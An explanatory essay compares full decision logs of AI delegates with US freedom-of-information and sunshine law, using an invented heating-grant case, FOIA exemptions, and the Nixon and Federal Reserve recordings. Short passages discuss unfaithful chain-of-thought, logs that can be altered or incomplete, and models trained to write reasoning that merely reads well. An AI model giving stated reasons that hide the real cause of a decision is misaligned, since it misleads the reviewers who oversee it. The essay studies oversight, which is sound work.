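# Complete decision records of AI delegates compared with public-records and open-meetings law

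## What a complete record is supposed to add

Public-records laws, called freedom-of-information laws in many countries, give people a right to obtain records that government holds. Open-meetings laws, or sunshine laws, require public bodies to deliberate and vote where the public can attend. In the United States, the Freedom of Information Act requires federal agencies to hand over documents on request, and the Government in the Sunshine Act opens the meetings of multi-member commissions. Other federal statutes open the meetings of advisory committees and require agencies to announce proposed regulations. These laws let people outside government see part of how officials reach decisions, and so notice error, favouritism or neglect.

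Public-records and open-meetings laws cover documents and meetings, but much deliberation happens outside both. An official might read a file on the train, form a view, discuss it with a colleague in the corridor and then write a two-line memo. The public may get the memo, but the deliberative-process exemption lets agencies withhold advice and drafts that precede a decision. Board members can make up their minds before an open session. Officials who know that the public may read their notes can also take fewer of them, which leaves less to release.

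An AI delegate, meaning an AI system with authority to make or carry out decisions for others, seems to escape most of this. It receives all its information and carries out all its actions as data, so its operator can keep a log, which is an automatic record of what a computer system received, produced or did. If the operator keeps everything, the decision record will include the inputs, outputs, actions and any written reasoning, making it far fuller than any official's file.

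### The argument that algorithms are easier to check

Before today's AI agents existed, Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2019) made this argument about hiring, lending and bail in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms*. They began with a difficulty in discrimination law, which is that a court has to find out why a firm hires fewer women than men. The manager may lie or may not know, since people often choose automatically and make up their reasons afterwards. One study they cite found that hiring managers look at a résumé for six seconds on average and spend 80% of that time on six items. Statistics are of limited help. If a firm has made ten hires in five years and twenty qualifications are relevant, nobody can tell whether it passed over an equally qualified applicant.

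Kleinberg and colleagues then split the algorithm in two. A "trainer" takes data about past cases and an outcome that somebody has chosen to predict, such as sales per employee, and produces a "screener" that scores each new applicant. Once a firm has stored both, an investigator can examine them in ways that are impossible with a human manager. She can see which outcome the firm chose and which data it supplied. She can change one fact about an applicant, such as by adding a high-school diploma, and check whether the screener now recommends hiring. She can also run her own training on the same data, and if her predictions are much better than the firm's, she has reason to suspect that somebody tampered with the original training. Where people can overrule the algorithm, the log can show each case in which they did.

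Kleinberg and colleagues argue that reading an algorithm's code won't show how it will behave; one has to run it. Testing it therefore depends on what the firm has kept, so they want the law to require firms to store every component, including training data, and make all of it available for examination and experiment. Without such rules, they warn, discrimination could become harder to detect than it is now. They concede that the rules would meet resistance. Web search and online advertising systems retrain so often that no record of their state at a given moment may survive. Storage also costs money, although they point out that after the 2008 crash Congress made firms keep records of every transaction in the $400 trillion swaps market. And companies that sell algorithms to government agencies don't want to reveal how their products work.

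In this account, a log is only part of what makes an algorithm checkable. Investigators can learn what happened from a log, but they need the working system to learn what would have happened in other circumstances. This is a problem for AI delegates because many of them run on a language model that belongs to a company. The agency using the delegate may hold the logs, while the company holds the model and its training data and may withdraw that version a year later. Two further differences weaken the analogy. A hiring screener predicts one stated outcome, whereas developers train a language model in several stages on enormous amounts of text and users then direct it in ordinary prose, so there is no single objective to inspect. Language models also commonly choose their words with some randomness, so one re-run proves little and an investigator would need many.

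### What the record would hold

In an invented case, a county lets an AI delegate decide applications for a winter heating grant. A household of two qualifies with a monthly income of up to $2,400, and the decision-maker may leave out income that is unlikely to continue. One applicant's payslips show $2,310 in wages and $150 in overtime each month. The delegate counts the overtime, arrives at $2,460 and refuses the grant. A complete decision record would contain the following.

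| Part of the record | In the heating-grant case |
|---|---|
| Model version | The exact release of the model and its settings on the day of the decision |
| Standing instructions | The county's text directing the delegate to apply the grant rules and refer doubtful cases to a caseworker |
| Prompt (the text or files that a person or program gives the system to act on) | The application form and two payslips |
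| Retrieved documents | The rulebook page on income limits; the applicant's file from the previous winter |
| Actions | A query to a wage database, an entry of "refused" in the case system, the sending of a letter |
| Outputs | The letter, which states that income is $60 over the limit |
| Chain of thought (the reasoning text that a model writes before its answer or action) | A passage noting that overtime appears on both payslips and treating it as regular income |

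Engineers who design logs for AI agents want to record much the same information. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) also lists the permissions in force during each action, the result of any automatic policy check, and whether somebody approved the action.

A human caseworker's file on the same application might hold the form, the payslips, the letter and perhaps one line of notes. The fuller record would also show a reviewer if the delegate had mistakenly retrieved last year's rulebook page, which had a lower limit. She can see that the rules allowed some discretion and that the delegate used it against the applicant. If the county can still run the same model, she can also rerun the case without the overtime, or keep the overtime and change only the applicant's postcode. If changing the postcode repeatedly turns the refusal into a grant, overtime was not the only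 reason for the refusal, whatever reason appears in the chain of thought.

### The computation in between

That last test is necessary because inputs and outputs do not include the computation that connects them. A language model works on tokens, units of text that average about three-quarters of an English word. It converts the input tokens into lists of numbers, runs these through a long series of arithmetic operations that use billions of values set during training, and calculates a probability for each possible next token. The system picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. An engineer who has the model and the exact input can recompute the intermediate numbers, but they are unlabeled, and a benefits reviewer could not find a reason in them.

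Much simpler systems have the same problem. Coglianese and Lehr (2019), in *Transparency and Algorithmic Governance*, give the example of a "random forest", which builds hundreds or thousands of small decision trees and combines their predictions. An analyst can follow the rules of any one tree but will learn nothing from them about how the whole forest reaches its predictions. Some of the patterns such methods use may mean nothing to a person. Coglianese and Lehr imagine a system that forecasts tax fraud partly from the third letter of the filer's surname.

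The chain of thought is in plain English, but that does not solve the problem. The same arithmetic produces both the reasoning text and the decision, and nothing in that process guarantees that the text reports what drove the decision. Researchers use experiments to measure the degree to which a stated reason reports what drove a decision, which they call faithfulness.

Some specialists in auditing AI agents deliberately leave the computation out of the audit. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) defines the unit of an audit as an action that a policy covers, such as a database query, a file operation, an approval or a hand-over to another agent. A record of these actions is probably enough to check whether a delegate broke a definite rule, but it is less clearly enough when the rule leaves room for judgement, as the county's overtime rule does.

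### Seeing, being given reasons, and holding to account

Coglianese and Lehr distinguish two kinds of transparency in American law. Public-records and open-meetings statutes provide "fishbowl" transparency, which lets the public see what government is doing. "Reasoned" transparency requires government to explain why it acted, with reasons based on facts and legal rules. It comes chiefly from the constitutional guarantee of due process and the statutes on administrative procedure. In *Goldberg v. Kelly*, a 1970 case about welfare payments, the Supreme Court held that the decision-maker should state the reasons for a decision and point to the evidence behind it. The applicant for the heating grant could claim something similar.

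Reasons in this legal sense are justifications, which Coglianese and Lehr distinguish from a historian's or journalist's account of why officials really acted. The legal test is whether the reasoning is sound, which is why they are optimistic about algorithms. They think machine learning challenges reason-giving more than openness, but that an agency can meet its legal duties by explaining an algorithm's purpose, design and basic functioning. In their view, neither reason-giving nor openness requires anything close to total disclosure. They were writing in 2019 about prediction tools that mostly advised human officials, and their conclusion covers only responsible use.

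Kleinberg and colleagues want the actual cause of a decision, because someone looking for discrimination needs it and a decision with a bad cause can still have a sound justification. The county's letter might satisfy a court on its face because the $60 figure is correct, even if the postcode caused the decision. A complete record is attractive because it seems to offer both the justification and the cause. On the evidence so far, it clearly improves the justification, but it helps identify the cause mainly when someone can also run the system again.

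Neither amounts to accountability as Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, defined it in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, a 2007 article on the European Union. He describes a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court, a parliament, an auditor or a superior. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can question the actor and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The consequences need not be formal penalties, and can include a veto or a ruined reputation, but they must be possible. Otherwise the actor is only volunteering information. Bovens calls freedom of information a very important prerequisite for accountability but says it is not enough, because publication does not oblige any particular body to examine what is published.

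In the heating grant case, the definition leaves open who the actor is. Bovens had officials and organisations in mind, and a fine or a dismissal has little effect on software. The party that has to answer must therefore be the county, the official who gave the delegate its authority, or the company that supplied it. Even a complete record does nothing for the applicant if it is kept on the company's server, where no hearing officer can demand it.

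### Five questions for any decision record

From all this come five questions, which apply as well to tape recordings of officials as to the logs of AI agents.

1. Is the record complete? Ordinary software logs offer no assurance of it: as *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) explains, an entry appears only where a programmer arranged for one. Gaps can also change the meaning of what remains. Nian and colleagues describe an agent whose record shows a database query followed by an email, and omits that a policy check had blocked a first version of the email and that a person approved the second. Nor can the record vouch for itself, since no entry reveals an event that nobody wrote down. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, therefore compares the agent's log with one that the agent does not write, such as that of the mail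 gateway through which every outgoing email must pass.

2. Is it unaltered? Nian and colleagues rank the protection of records in four steps. At the bottom, anyone with access can change an entry without trace. Next come logs that accept additions but no deletions, then logs in which each entry carries a mathematical fingerprint of the one before, so that a later change breaks the chain. At the top are digitally signed logs that an outsider can verify. Of the existing approaches they surveyed, only two had any such cryptographic or tamper-evident protection. Even a signed chain protects only the entries in it, and an operator with the sole copy and the signing keys could rebuild the whole thing. Zhao wants another party to hold a checkpoint.

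3. Can people search it and read it? One heating-grant decision might fill several pages, and a county makes thousands. Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, treat this as a property in its own right. They use "auditability" for whether someone can reconstruct an agent's actions and "legibility" for whether people can understand them, and they ask developers for summaries and explanations in place of opaque lists of events.

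4. Does it explain the decision? Nian and colleagues see no need for a separate heading here, on the ground that a record with enough detail about each action largely takes care of interpretation. That works for a question such as whether a person approved an email. It does not settle why the delegate counted the overtime, and Zhao's own worked example stops at a similar point: with every record present, the auditor still cannot tell what the human approver understood or intended.

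5. Who can see it and act on it? This is Bovens's forum, with some practical matters attached. Custody decides who can alter, delete or release the record, and retention decides how long there is anything to release. Privacy pulls the other way. A complete log of the heating-grant case contains the applicant's wages, address and family circumstances, and *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* warns that full logs make valuable targets for thieves. It recommends encryption, limits on the purposes for which anyone may open the log, and managed retention. Each of these protects the applicant, and each also narrows the circle of people who could find out that her postcode mattered.

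## What United States open-government law reaches and what it misses

The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) is the main law governing public access to federal records in the United States. Congress passed it in 1966 because the earlier law gave outsiders almost no right to see records. Agencies could withhold information "in the public interest" or for good cause, and a person who disagreed had no right under that law to go to court. Barczewski's (2024) overview for Congress, *The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA)*, reports that the Act's drafters saw the old provisions as agencies' main legal excuse for secrecy.

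FOIA requires agencies to publish their general rules in the *Federal Register*, the government's official journal. They must also post some material online without a request, including final opinions in individual cases and staff manuals that affect the public. Everything else is available on request unless an exemption applies. If a federal agency ran the heating-grant scheme, the text that instructs its AI delegate would closely resemble a staff manual, so there would be a good argument for posting it. Somebody who wanted to see the log of a single decision would have to request it.

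### Making a request and going to court

The U.S. Code lets "any person" request records, including companies, reporters and foreigners, with a narrow exception for foreign governments that approach intelligence agencies. The requester does not have to give a reason, but she must describe the records well enough for the agency to find them. The agency then has 20 working days to decide, and up to ten more in unusual circumstances, such as a request for a huge number of documents. If it refuses, it must give its reasons and name the people responsible. She can appeal to the head of the agency and, if that fails, sue in a federal district court. She can also sue if the agency misses its deadline.

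In court the rules favour the requester. The agency must justify withholding the documents, and the judge considers the refusal afresh and may read the documents in private. The judge can order their release and make the government pay the requester's legal fees. If the judge does both and also finds signs of arbitrary conduct, the Special Counsel, an independent federal official, must consider disciplinary action against whoever was responsible.

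This satisfies most of Bovens's definition of accountability, but only for the refusal to release a document. The judge decides whether the agency wrongly withheld the document and has no say over the decision it describes. Few disputes reach a judge. In *Adoption of Recommendations* (2014), the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that studies how agencies work, reports between 280 and 388 FOIA lawsuits a year from 2007 to 2013. Agencies received about 650,000 requests in 2012. According to ACUS, most observers assume that many people with a good case give up because of the cost and delay.

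FOIA covers the federal executive branch and leaves out Congress, the courts, and state and local government. The county in the heating-grant case would instead be subject to its state's public-records law. All fifty states have such a law, as the law professor Hannah Bloch-Wehba notes in the Knight Institute's *Transparency's AI Problem*, and many follow FOIA closely. FOIA also leaves out the President's immediate staff. In *Kissinger v. Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press* (1980), the Supreme Court refused access to transcripts of telephone calls that Henry Kissinger made as national security adviser, because the President's personal advisers are not an "agency" under FOIA.

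### What counts as an agency record

The right of access applies only to "agency records", a phrase that Congress did not define in 1966. The Supreme Court supplied a test in *Department of Justice v. Tax Analysts* (1989). Tax Analysts, a publisher, wanted the court rulings that the department's tax lawyers received in their cases. The department objected that the rulings came from the courts, but the Supreme Court ordered their release because the department had obtained them and controlled them when the request arrived.

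The agency must have created or obtained the material and must also control it at the time of the request. To decide whether the agency controls the material, judges consider whether it can use and dispose of the material, whether its staff relied on it, and whether it became part of the agency's files, according to a National Law Review article on chatbot records.

Nine years earlier, in *Forsham v. Harris* (1980), the Court had ruled that data an agency has a right to obtain, but has not obtained, are not agency records. Federal grants had paid for a long study of diabetes treatments, and doctors who doubted its conclusions asked the government for the underlying patient data, which the researchers still held. The Court ruled that FOIA did not oblige the government to obtain the data for them.

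*Forsham* suggests that the public has no claim to an AI delegate's log if the company that supplies the delegate keeps the log on its own servers and the agency has never asked for a copy, even if the contract lets the agency ask. Congress has since extended FOIA to records that a contractor maintains for an agency "for the purposes of records management", but this would not obviously cover a log that a company keeps for its own reasons. Bloch-Wehba writes in the Knight Institute essay that NASA received dozens of requests about the 2003 breakup of the space shuttle Columbia, but requesters could not get the records of its main shuttle contractor.

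Moving a delegate's log onto a government computer may not make it an agency record under the Freedom of Information Act. In *Cause of Action Institute v. Office of Management and Budget* (2021), a federal appeals court held that officials' automatically recorded browsing histories were not agency records, because the agencies had not used or relied on them and employees largely decided whether to keep or delete them. On this reasoning, even a complete log can fall outside the Act if nobody at the agency ever opened it. A log is more likely to qualify if the agency sets the retention period and uses the log to check decisions.

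The timing of a FOIA request also matters. Kissinger gave the notes of his telephone calls as Secretary of State to the Library of Congress before the Reporters Committee requested them, and the Supreme Court held that the State Department was not withholding records it no longer had. If an agency deletes its AI delegate's logs after 90 days, a later FOIA request will not recover them, though the deletion may violate other laws on preserving records.

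### The exemption for advice and drafts

Even if something counts as an agency record, the agency can withhold it under any of nine exemptions. They cover classified information, internal personnel rules, matters that another statute keeps secret, trade secrets, internal memoranda, personal privacy, law enforcement, reports on banks, and data about wells. The exemptions permit withholding but do not require it, and the agency must release whatever it can reasonably separate from the exempt parts.

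Exemption 5 covers memoranda and letters within or between agencies that "would not be available by law" to someone suing the agency. Congress thus borrowed the privileges that already applied in lawsuits, such as attorney-client privilege. The most distinctive of them is the deliberative-process privilege.

To qualify for this privilege, a document must be predecisional, meaning written before the agency settled the matter, and deliberative, meaning written to help the agency decide. Suppose an official sends her director three pages recommending that overtime count as income in heating-grant cases. If the director has not yet decided, the agency can probably withhold them. A page that explains the rule to the public after he has decided is not exempt. A table of how many applicants earn overtime is usually not exempt either, because courts generally require agencies to release purely factual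 material if they can separate it from the advice.

The privilege is meant to protect candour. The argument is that officials who expect their advice to become public will hedge it, and the agency will make worse decisions. The Supreme Court relied on this argument in *NLRB v. Sears, Roebuck & Co.* (1975). The National Labor Relations Board handles complaints of unfair treatment by employers and unions. When its regional offices were unsure whether to take up a complaint, they asked the board's General Counsel, whose office replied in a memorandum. Sears, the retailer, asked for a set of these memoranda.

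The Court divided the memoranda by their effect. A memorandum telling the regional office to drop a complaint ended the matter because the person complaining had no further recourse, so it was a final opinion that the board had to release. The board could keep a memorandum telling the office to go ahead, since that only began a case the board would decide later. The Court reasoned that publishing the explanation for a decision already made does little harm to candour, while the public has a strong interest in knowing the reasons an agency adopted. It also held that an agency loses the privilege for earlier advice if it expressly adopts that advice as its explanation. The Court added that FOIA does not require agencies to write opinions they would not otherwise have written, so there is no record to request when an official decides without writing anything down.

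*U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service v. Sierra Club* (2021) concerned the line between a draft and a decision. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) was preparing a rule on the structures that draw cooling water into power stations and factories, because these structures can kill fish. Two wildlife agencies had to advise it on whether the rule would jeopardize endangered species. In 2013 their staff wrote drafts concluding that it would. Senior officials did not approve the drafts or send them to the EPA, and discussions continued. The EPA changed its proposal, and in 2014 the wildlife agencies issued a joint opinion finding no jeopardy.

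The Sierra Club, an environmental group, argued that the drafts were in practice the agencies' final position on the 2013 version of the rule. The Court disagreed by seven votes to two. Justice Barrett wrote that a document is final when the agency treats it as its settled view, not merely because nothing came after it. She added that courts could still act if an agency disguised a real decision as a draft.

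Under the two tests, the public could read the opinion that found no jeopardy but not the earlier drafts that had found jeopardy, although those drafts would have helped most in understanding how the finding changed. The exemption protects the part of the decision record most likely to explain the decision.

Congress narrowed the exemption in 2016. The deliberative-process privilege no longer covers records that were at least 25 years old when requested. Congress also barred agencies from withholding records under almost any exemption unless they reasonably foresee that disclosure would harm an interest the exemption protects. FOIA Wiki's *Foreseeable Harm Standard* quotes a ruling against the Federal Emergency Management Agency, which had claimed the privilege without explaining how disclosure would discourage candid discussion. The court held that, without that explanation, the agency had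 to release the documents.

### Requests, delays and Exemption 5 in 2025

Agencies received 1,707,197 FOIA requests in the 2025 fiscal year, according to the Department of Justice's *2025 Annual FOIA Report Summary* (2026). That was 13.7% more than the year before and more than twice as many as in 2015. They processed 1,635,055. The number of requests past the legal deadline rose by 27% to 339,671, while FOIA staffing fell from 5,628 full-time equivalents to 4,823. Even requests classed as "simple" took 49 days on average.

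Agencies decided what to release in about half of the processed requests. They granted 19% of these in full and 75% in part, and refused 6% completely. Another 30% of all processed requests ended because the agency found no records.

Exemption 5 accounted for 6.03% of the exemptions that agencies cited, against 61% for the two privacy exemptions. This figure is a poor guide to how much deliberation stays hidden, because it counts citations, and one citation may cover a single line or a thousand pages. Most requests also have little to do with policy. The Department of Homeland Security alone received 60% of all requests, many from people who want immigration files. Exemption 5 would probably account for a far larger share of citations in requests that ask why an agency chose one rule over another.

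### Meetings in the open

The Government in the Sunshine Act of 1976 covers meetings of federal agencies headed by two or more members, most of whom the President appoints with the Senate's consent. These agencies include the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC). ACUS's *Government in the Sunshine Act*, a reference guide, puts their number at about 50, while the 2014 recommendation gives about 70. The Act does not cover a department headed by a single secretary, however many people help make its decisions.

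The U.S. Code's *Open meetings* section defines a meeting as deliberations among enough members to act for the agency, where those deliberations "determine or result in the joint conduct or disposition of official agency business". The agency must announce such a meeting, in most cases a week ahead, and let the public watch, but doesn't have to let them speak.

An agency can close a meeting under one of ten exemptions if a majority of the whole membership votes to do so. Most of the exemptions match those in FOIA, but none corresponds to FOIA's Exemption 5. ACUS explains that Congress wanted deliberation among the members to be as open as possible. An agency can still close a meeting if openness would probably set off financial speculation or frustrate an action it is planning, or if the members are discussing a lawsuit or a formal case before them.

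When an agency closes a meeting, it must make a full transcript or recording. For meetings about bank reports, market-sensitive information or litigation, it may keep detailed minutes instead. It must release every part of the record that is not exempt, and keep the full record for at least two years. The Act does not require such a record for open meetings, so the most complete records it requires are of discussions that the public could not attend.

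Enforcement of the Sunshine Act is weak. A court can order an agency to release the transcript and obey the law in the future, but ACUS reports that no court has ever reversed an agency's action because of a violation.

### Where the deliberation went

Members of a commission can avoid an open meeting by making a decision without meeting. The most common method is written voting, which lawyers call notational voting. Staff circulate a proposal with supporting papers, and each member marks a vote. An appeals court approved the practice in 1978, two years after the Act passed.

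Agencies now routinely decide matters by written vote instead of in a meeting. *The Government in the Sunshine Act in the 21st Century* (Bull 2014) includes a survey of 32 agencies, 14 of which settled more than three-quarters of their business this way. The proportion varied widely between agencies, and the survey did not separate trivial matters from important ones, so it does not show how many important decisions agencies made without a meeting. The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS) drew on the study for its 2014 recommendation. Agencies told ACUS that they could not work efficiently if they had to reach every substantive decision in a full meeting.

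Members can also avoid the Act by talking in groups smaller than a quorum. A five-member commission usually has a quorum of three, so any two members can talk in private, and the chair can speak to each of the other four in turn. Assistants can carry views between offices. Private talks are harder at three-member agencies, because two members make a quorum and any substantive talk between them may count as a meeting.

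The Supreme Court gave agency members more room for private discussion in *FCC v. ITT World Communications, Inc.* (1984). It unanimously rejected the argument of ITT, an overseas telecommunications company, that informal conferences between FCC members and foreign officials about overseas telecommunications should have been public. The Court noted that three commissioners attended, too few for a quorum of the full commission, and that the talks did not decide any official business. It added that Congress had accepted that government cannot work entirely in public and that members need informal background discussions to clarify issues.

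The decision also changed practice at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. According to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, the commission had since 1977 treated any discussion among three or more commissioners as a meeting. It later adopted the Court's narrower definition, which covers only discussions specific enough that members are likely to form fairly firm positions. An environmental group challenged the change, and in *Natural Resources Defense Council v. NRC* (2000) an appeals court sided with the commission.

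ACUS had already described the general pattern in *Improvements in the Administration of the Government in the Sunshine Act* (1984). Agency members had become reluctant to discuss some important matters at all. In some agencies, they had shifted from group discussion to one-on-one conversations, messages through staff and memoranda. This weakened the members as a body and strengthened the chair and the staff. Congress had expected any awkwardness to fade as members adjusted, but ACUS found that it had not. Members of the public also complained that agencies closed meetings on technicalities, and that observers often couldn't follow the open ones without the papers the commissioners had.

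ACUS has tried more than once to find a compromise between private discussion and public disclosure. In 1995 a special committee proposed a trial in which agency members could meet privately if they published a detailed summary within five days. In return, they would stop deciding important matters by written vote and would hold regular public meetings. ACUS closed temporarily soon afterwards, and its full assembly never considered the plan. In 2014 ACUS made a more modest recommendation, that agencies describe the business they settle by written vote or in closed meetings. The description need not cover what individual members said or any other part of the discussion before the decision.

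The move to written voting creates more documents but reveals less of the commissioners' reasoning. If commissioners debate in a meeting, the public can usually attend, and the agency can't close the meeting merely to protect their deliberations. If they put the same arguments in memoranda, FOIA applies, and the agency can claim Exemption 5 to withhold them. The public will still learn how each member voted, because FOIA requires agencies to publish final votes.

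### Whether officials write less down

Critics of public-records law fear that it leads officials to talk instead of writing things down, or to keep minutes too bland to be useful. This "chilling effect" would reduce public access and also leave later officials not knowing why their predecessors acted. Tony Blair, whose government passed Britain's Freedom of Information Act in 2000, wrote in his memoirs that he regretted it, partly because he thought ministers needed to debate in confidence.

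*The Impact of the Freedom of Information Act on Central Government in the UK* (2010), by Hazell, Worthy and Glover of University College London, is the best-known test. They studied the Act's first years in operation, from 2005, by interviewing officials, surveying requesters and examining press coverage. They found only isolated cases in which officials recorded less because of the Act. Officials more often thought that lacking a record a court or inquiry later wanted would be worse than having to publish one. Where record-keeping had declined, the researchers saw other likely causes, including e-mail, pressure of work and the informal style of Blair's government.

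The finding deserves some weight, since the researchers looked for the effect and interviewed the people who would have produced it. But interviews are an unreliable way to detect it, because an official who had stopped taking notes would have to admit to unprofessional behaviour, and no archive contains the memoranda that people decided not to write. The British Act has exemptions for policy advice, and ministers can veto some releases. The officials in the study could therefore expect much of their advice to stay private, so their behaviour is weak evidence of what they would do if everything became public.

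In 2012, former ministers and senior civil servants insisted to the House of Commons Justice Committee that the chilling effect was real, but the committee could not conclude with any certainty that the Act had caused one.

ACUS's 1984 finding is firmer, and it is consistent with the British one. An open meeting exposes officials while they are still thinking, whereas a records law exposes them later, if somebody asks, and usually after an official has redacted the advice, so the two probably differ in their effects. But ACUS gave no measure of how much discussion had shrunk, and the commissioners who complained had an interest in looser rules. The Federal Reserve's transcripts have allowed researchers to run a stronger test, comparing what officials said before and after they knew that a full record would become public.

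### Candour when the adviser is a machine

The case for protecting deliberation holds even if officials write as much as before, because an adviser who expects publication may write more cautiously. A junior official may leave out a warning that the secretary's favourite scheme will fail, and nobody can count such omissions. Groups have a further reason to want privacy. In its 1984 recommendation, ACUS quoted an older defence of commissions, which is that members must explain their reasons to colleagues who may disagree, and persuade them. People do this better in private, where they can suggest a half-formed idea, hear why it is wrong and drop it without the risk of looking weak.

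Courts have given two reasons besides candour for letting agencies withhold internal deliberations, and an appeals court set out both in *Coastal States Gas Corp. v. Department of Energy* (1980). The reasons are to keep people from learning of a policy before the agency has adopted it, and to avoid misleading the public with reasons that an official suggested but the agency did not act on.

Candour is the weakest of the three justifications when the author is an AI delegate, because a language model has no career that blunt writing could damage. Since 2016, an agency withholding records has had to identify a foreseeable harm from disclosure. If it withheld only the delegate's chain of thought, it would struggle to explain whose candour disclosure would harm.

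The rest of the log is different because people write the prompts. An official might ask the system to list the weakest points in her director's plan. If she expects the question to appear in the press, she may not ask it, or may ask it on a private account, and the agency loses a useful check. Another official might ask for a lawful-sounding reason to turn down applications from one part of the county. The public would want to see that prompt, and its disclosure would embarrass its author just as much. Exemption 5 does not distinguish between the two prompts. The company that built the system also has a reputation to protect. If it knew that every chain of thought would be public, it might train its models to write reasoning that reads well, which would make the log less informative.

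The concern about premature disclosure applies fully to machines. A draft rule that would move share prices is just as sensitive if software wrote it, but the need for secrecy ends when the agency announces the rule.

The worry that disclosure will mislead the public may be even greater with an AI delegate. A model can write out several grounds for a decision and discard all but one, and a reader may mistake a discarded ground for the one it kept. The written reasoning also may not reflect how the model reached its decision, but that is a poor argument for secrecy, since outsiders need to see the reasoning to test it.

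All three reasons also depend on somebody still deciding. In the heating-grant case, no official weighs the delegate's reasoning before the refusal goes out. The chain of thought comes before the decision, so it looks predecisional as the Court used the term in *Sierra Club*. Yet apart from the short letter, it may be the only account of why the agency refused, and in *Sears* the Court gave the public a strong claim to the reasons behind a decision that ends a case. A judge could reasonably rule either way. According to the National Law Review, no federal appeals court has yet ruled even on the simpler question of whether officials' ChatGPT transcripts are agency records.

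## Human deliberations recorded in full: the Nixon tapes and the Federal Reserve transcripts

President Richard Nixon recorded nearly all his working conversations from February 1971 to July 1973. The committee that sets US interest rates has taped its meetings since the 1970s. Both sets of recordings include the kind of discussion before a decision that public-records and open-meetings laws mostly do not cover. Nixon expected to keep control of his tapes, and the committee's members believed staff erased theirs, so for years neither expected an outside audience.

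### How Nixon came to record himself

Nixon had his predecessor's recording equipment removed when he took office in 1969. According to the Nixon Library's guide *White House Tapes* (2019), he changed his mind because he wanted a full record for his memoirs and worried that people misreported what he had told them. His aides tried note-takers, but Nixon found them intrusive and thought their notes missed nuances. In February 1971 the Secret Service put microphones in the Oval Office and the Cabinet Room. It later extended the system to Nixon's second office, several telephones and Camp David.

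Most of the recorders started whenever they picked up a sound, because Nixon's chief of staff, H. R. Haldeman, thought the president would forget to switch them on. Nobody chose what to record, so the tapes resemble an AI delegate's log more than an official's notes.

The Miller Center's *About Nixon's Secret White House Tapes* puts the Nixon tapes at roughly 3,700 hours, the usual figure. The Nixon Library counts about 22,700 conversations totaling 2,719 hours. The gap may come partly from what archivists call room noise, since the machines also picked up television, music and cleaners. The recordings are hard to follow because the Secret Service used very thin tape at the slowest speed to avoid changing reels often.

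### From disclosure to resignation

In the summer of 1973 a Senate committee was investigating Watergate, the burglary of the Democratic Party's offices in June 1972 and the White House's attempts to hide its connection to the break-in. John Dean, Nixon's former lawyer, had accused the president's circle of a cover-up, and it was largely his word against theirs. On July 16 Alexander Butterfield, an aide who had helped to install the White House recorders, told the committee about them in public. The White House shut down the last of them that day.

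The committee voted unanimously to subpoena the tapes. Nixon refused, the committee sued, and a federal court dismissed the case for lack of jurisdiction. Archibald Cox, the special prosecutor in charge of the criminal investigation, also subpoenaed the tapes, and a trial judge and then an appeals court upheld his subpoena. Nixon offered Cox written transcripts instead, which one senator, John Stennis, would check against the tapes. Stennis was 72, in poor health and known to be hard of hearing. Cox declined, saying that he could not rely on one side's version of the evidence.

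On October 20 Nixon ordered the attorney general to fire Cox. The attorney general and his deputy resigned, and the third-ranking official carried out the order. Public anger was so great that the next special prosecutor, Leon Jaworski, had more independence than Cox.

Jaworski soon learned that two of the tapes he wanted were missing and that a third, from three days after the burglary, had a gap of 18½ minutes. The White House called the erasure an accident, and Nixon's secretary, Rose Mary Woods, said she had caused it by mistake. In April 1974 Jaworski subpoenaed 64 more tapes. Nixon claimed executive privilege, the president's right to keep internal discussions confidential. In *United States v. Nixon*, decided on July 24, the Supreme Court accepted that the privilege exists but ruled against him 8–0. One of the tapes he had to surrender, from June 23, 1972, recorded him agreeing to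 have the CIA ask the FBI to limit its investigation. He resigned on August 9.

Witnesses disputed whether President Nixon had joined the cover-up. The tapes settled the question, but only because a prosecutor could demand them and courts would enforce the demand. The Senate committee asked for the same material and got none of it through the courts. Prosecutors needed very little of the record. The History News Network's *Why Aren't All the Nixon Tapes Now Available?* reports that they used 12½ hours of it in the Watergate trials, which is about a third of one percent of the total usually cited.

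### Who kept the tapes

Before Nixon, presidents owned their records. Within a month of resigning, Nixon signed an agreement with Arthur Sampson, the head of the government's property agency. The government would store the tapes behind a lock that needed two keys, one of them Nixon's, and would own them from 1979. But Nixon could order them destroyed, and even if he didn't, the government had to destroy them on September 1, 1984, or at his death if he died sooner.

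Congress overrode the agreement in December 1974 with the Presidential Recordings and Materials Preservation Act, which gave the National Archives custody of the tapes and required it to publish the truth about Watergate at the earliest reasonable date. Nixon challenged the law, and the Supreme Court upheld it in 1977.

Publication took far longer than Congress had intended. Two archivists listened to every tape in full and wrote lists of subjects, because accurate transcripts took too long. They also had to cut out private conversations and return them to Nixon, who fought many of the releases. When he died in 1994, the public could hear 63 hours. The historian Stanley Kutler and the advocacy group Public Citizen had sued for more, and a 1996 settlement set a schedule for the rest. The Archives issued the last instalment in August 2013, 40 years after the recordings stopped. PRI's *Final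 Nixon tapes released to public span Soviet summit, Watergate* (2013) reported that hundreds of hours were still sealed to protect national security and privacy.

If a company keeps an AI delegate's logs on its own servers, under a contract that lets it delete them, it has much the same control over those logs as Nixon had over his tapes under his agreement with Sampson. Congress could intervene in 1974 because it was already widely known that the tapes existed and mattered.

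### The transcripts the Federal Reserve forgot

The tapes from the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, led to no resignations, but researchers can use them to test how officials change once they know that the public will read every word. The Nixon tapes cannot show this.

The Federal Reserve's Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC) meets eight times a year to set a target for short-term interest rates. Nineteen people take part when every seat is filled, and 12 of them vote at any one time. Seven are governors in Washington, whom the President nominates for terms of up to 14 years. The other 12 are presidents of regional Federal Reserve Banks, whose boards appoint them. The public cannot vote any of them out, so outsiders depend heavily on learning how they reason.

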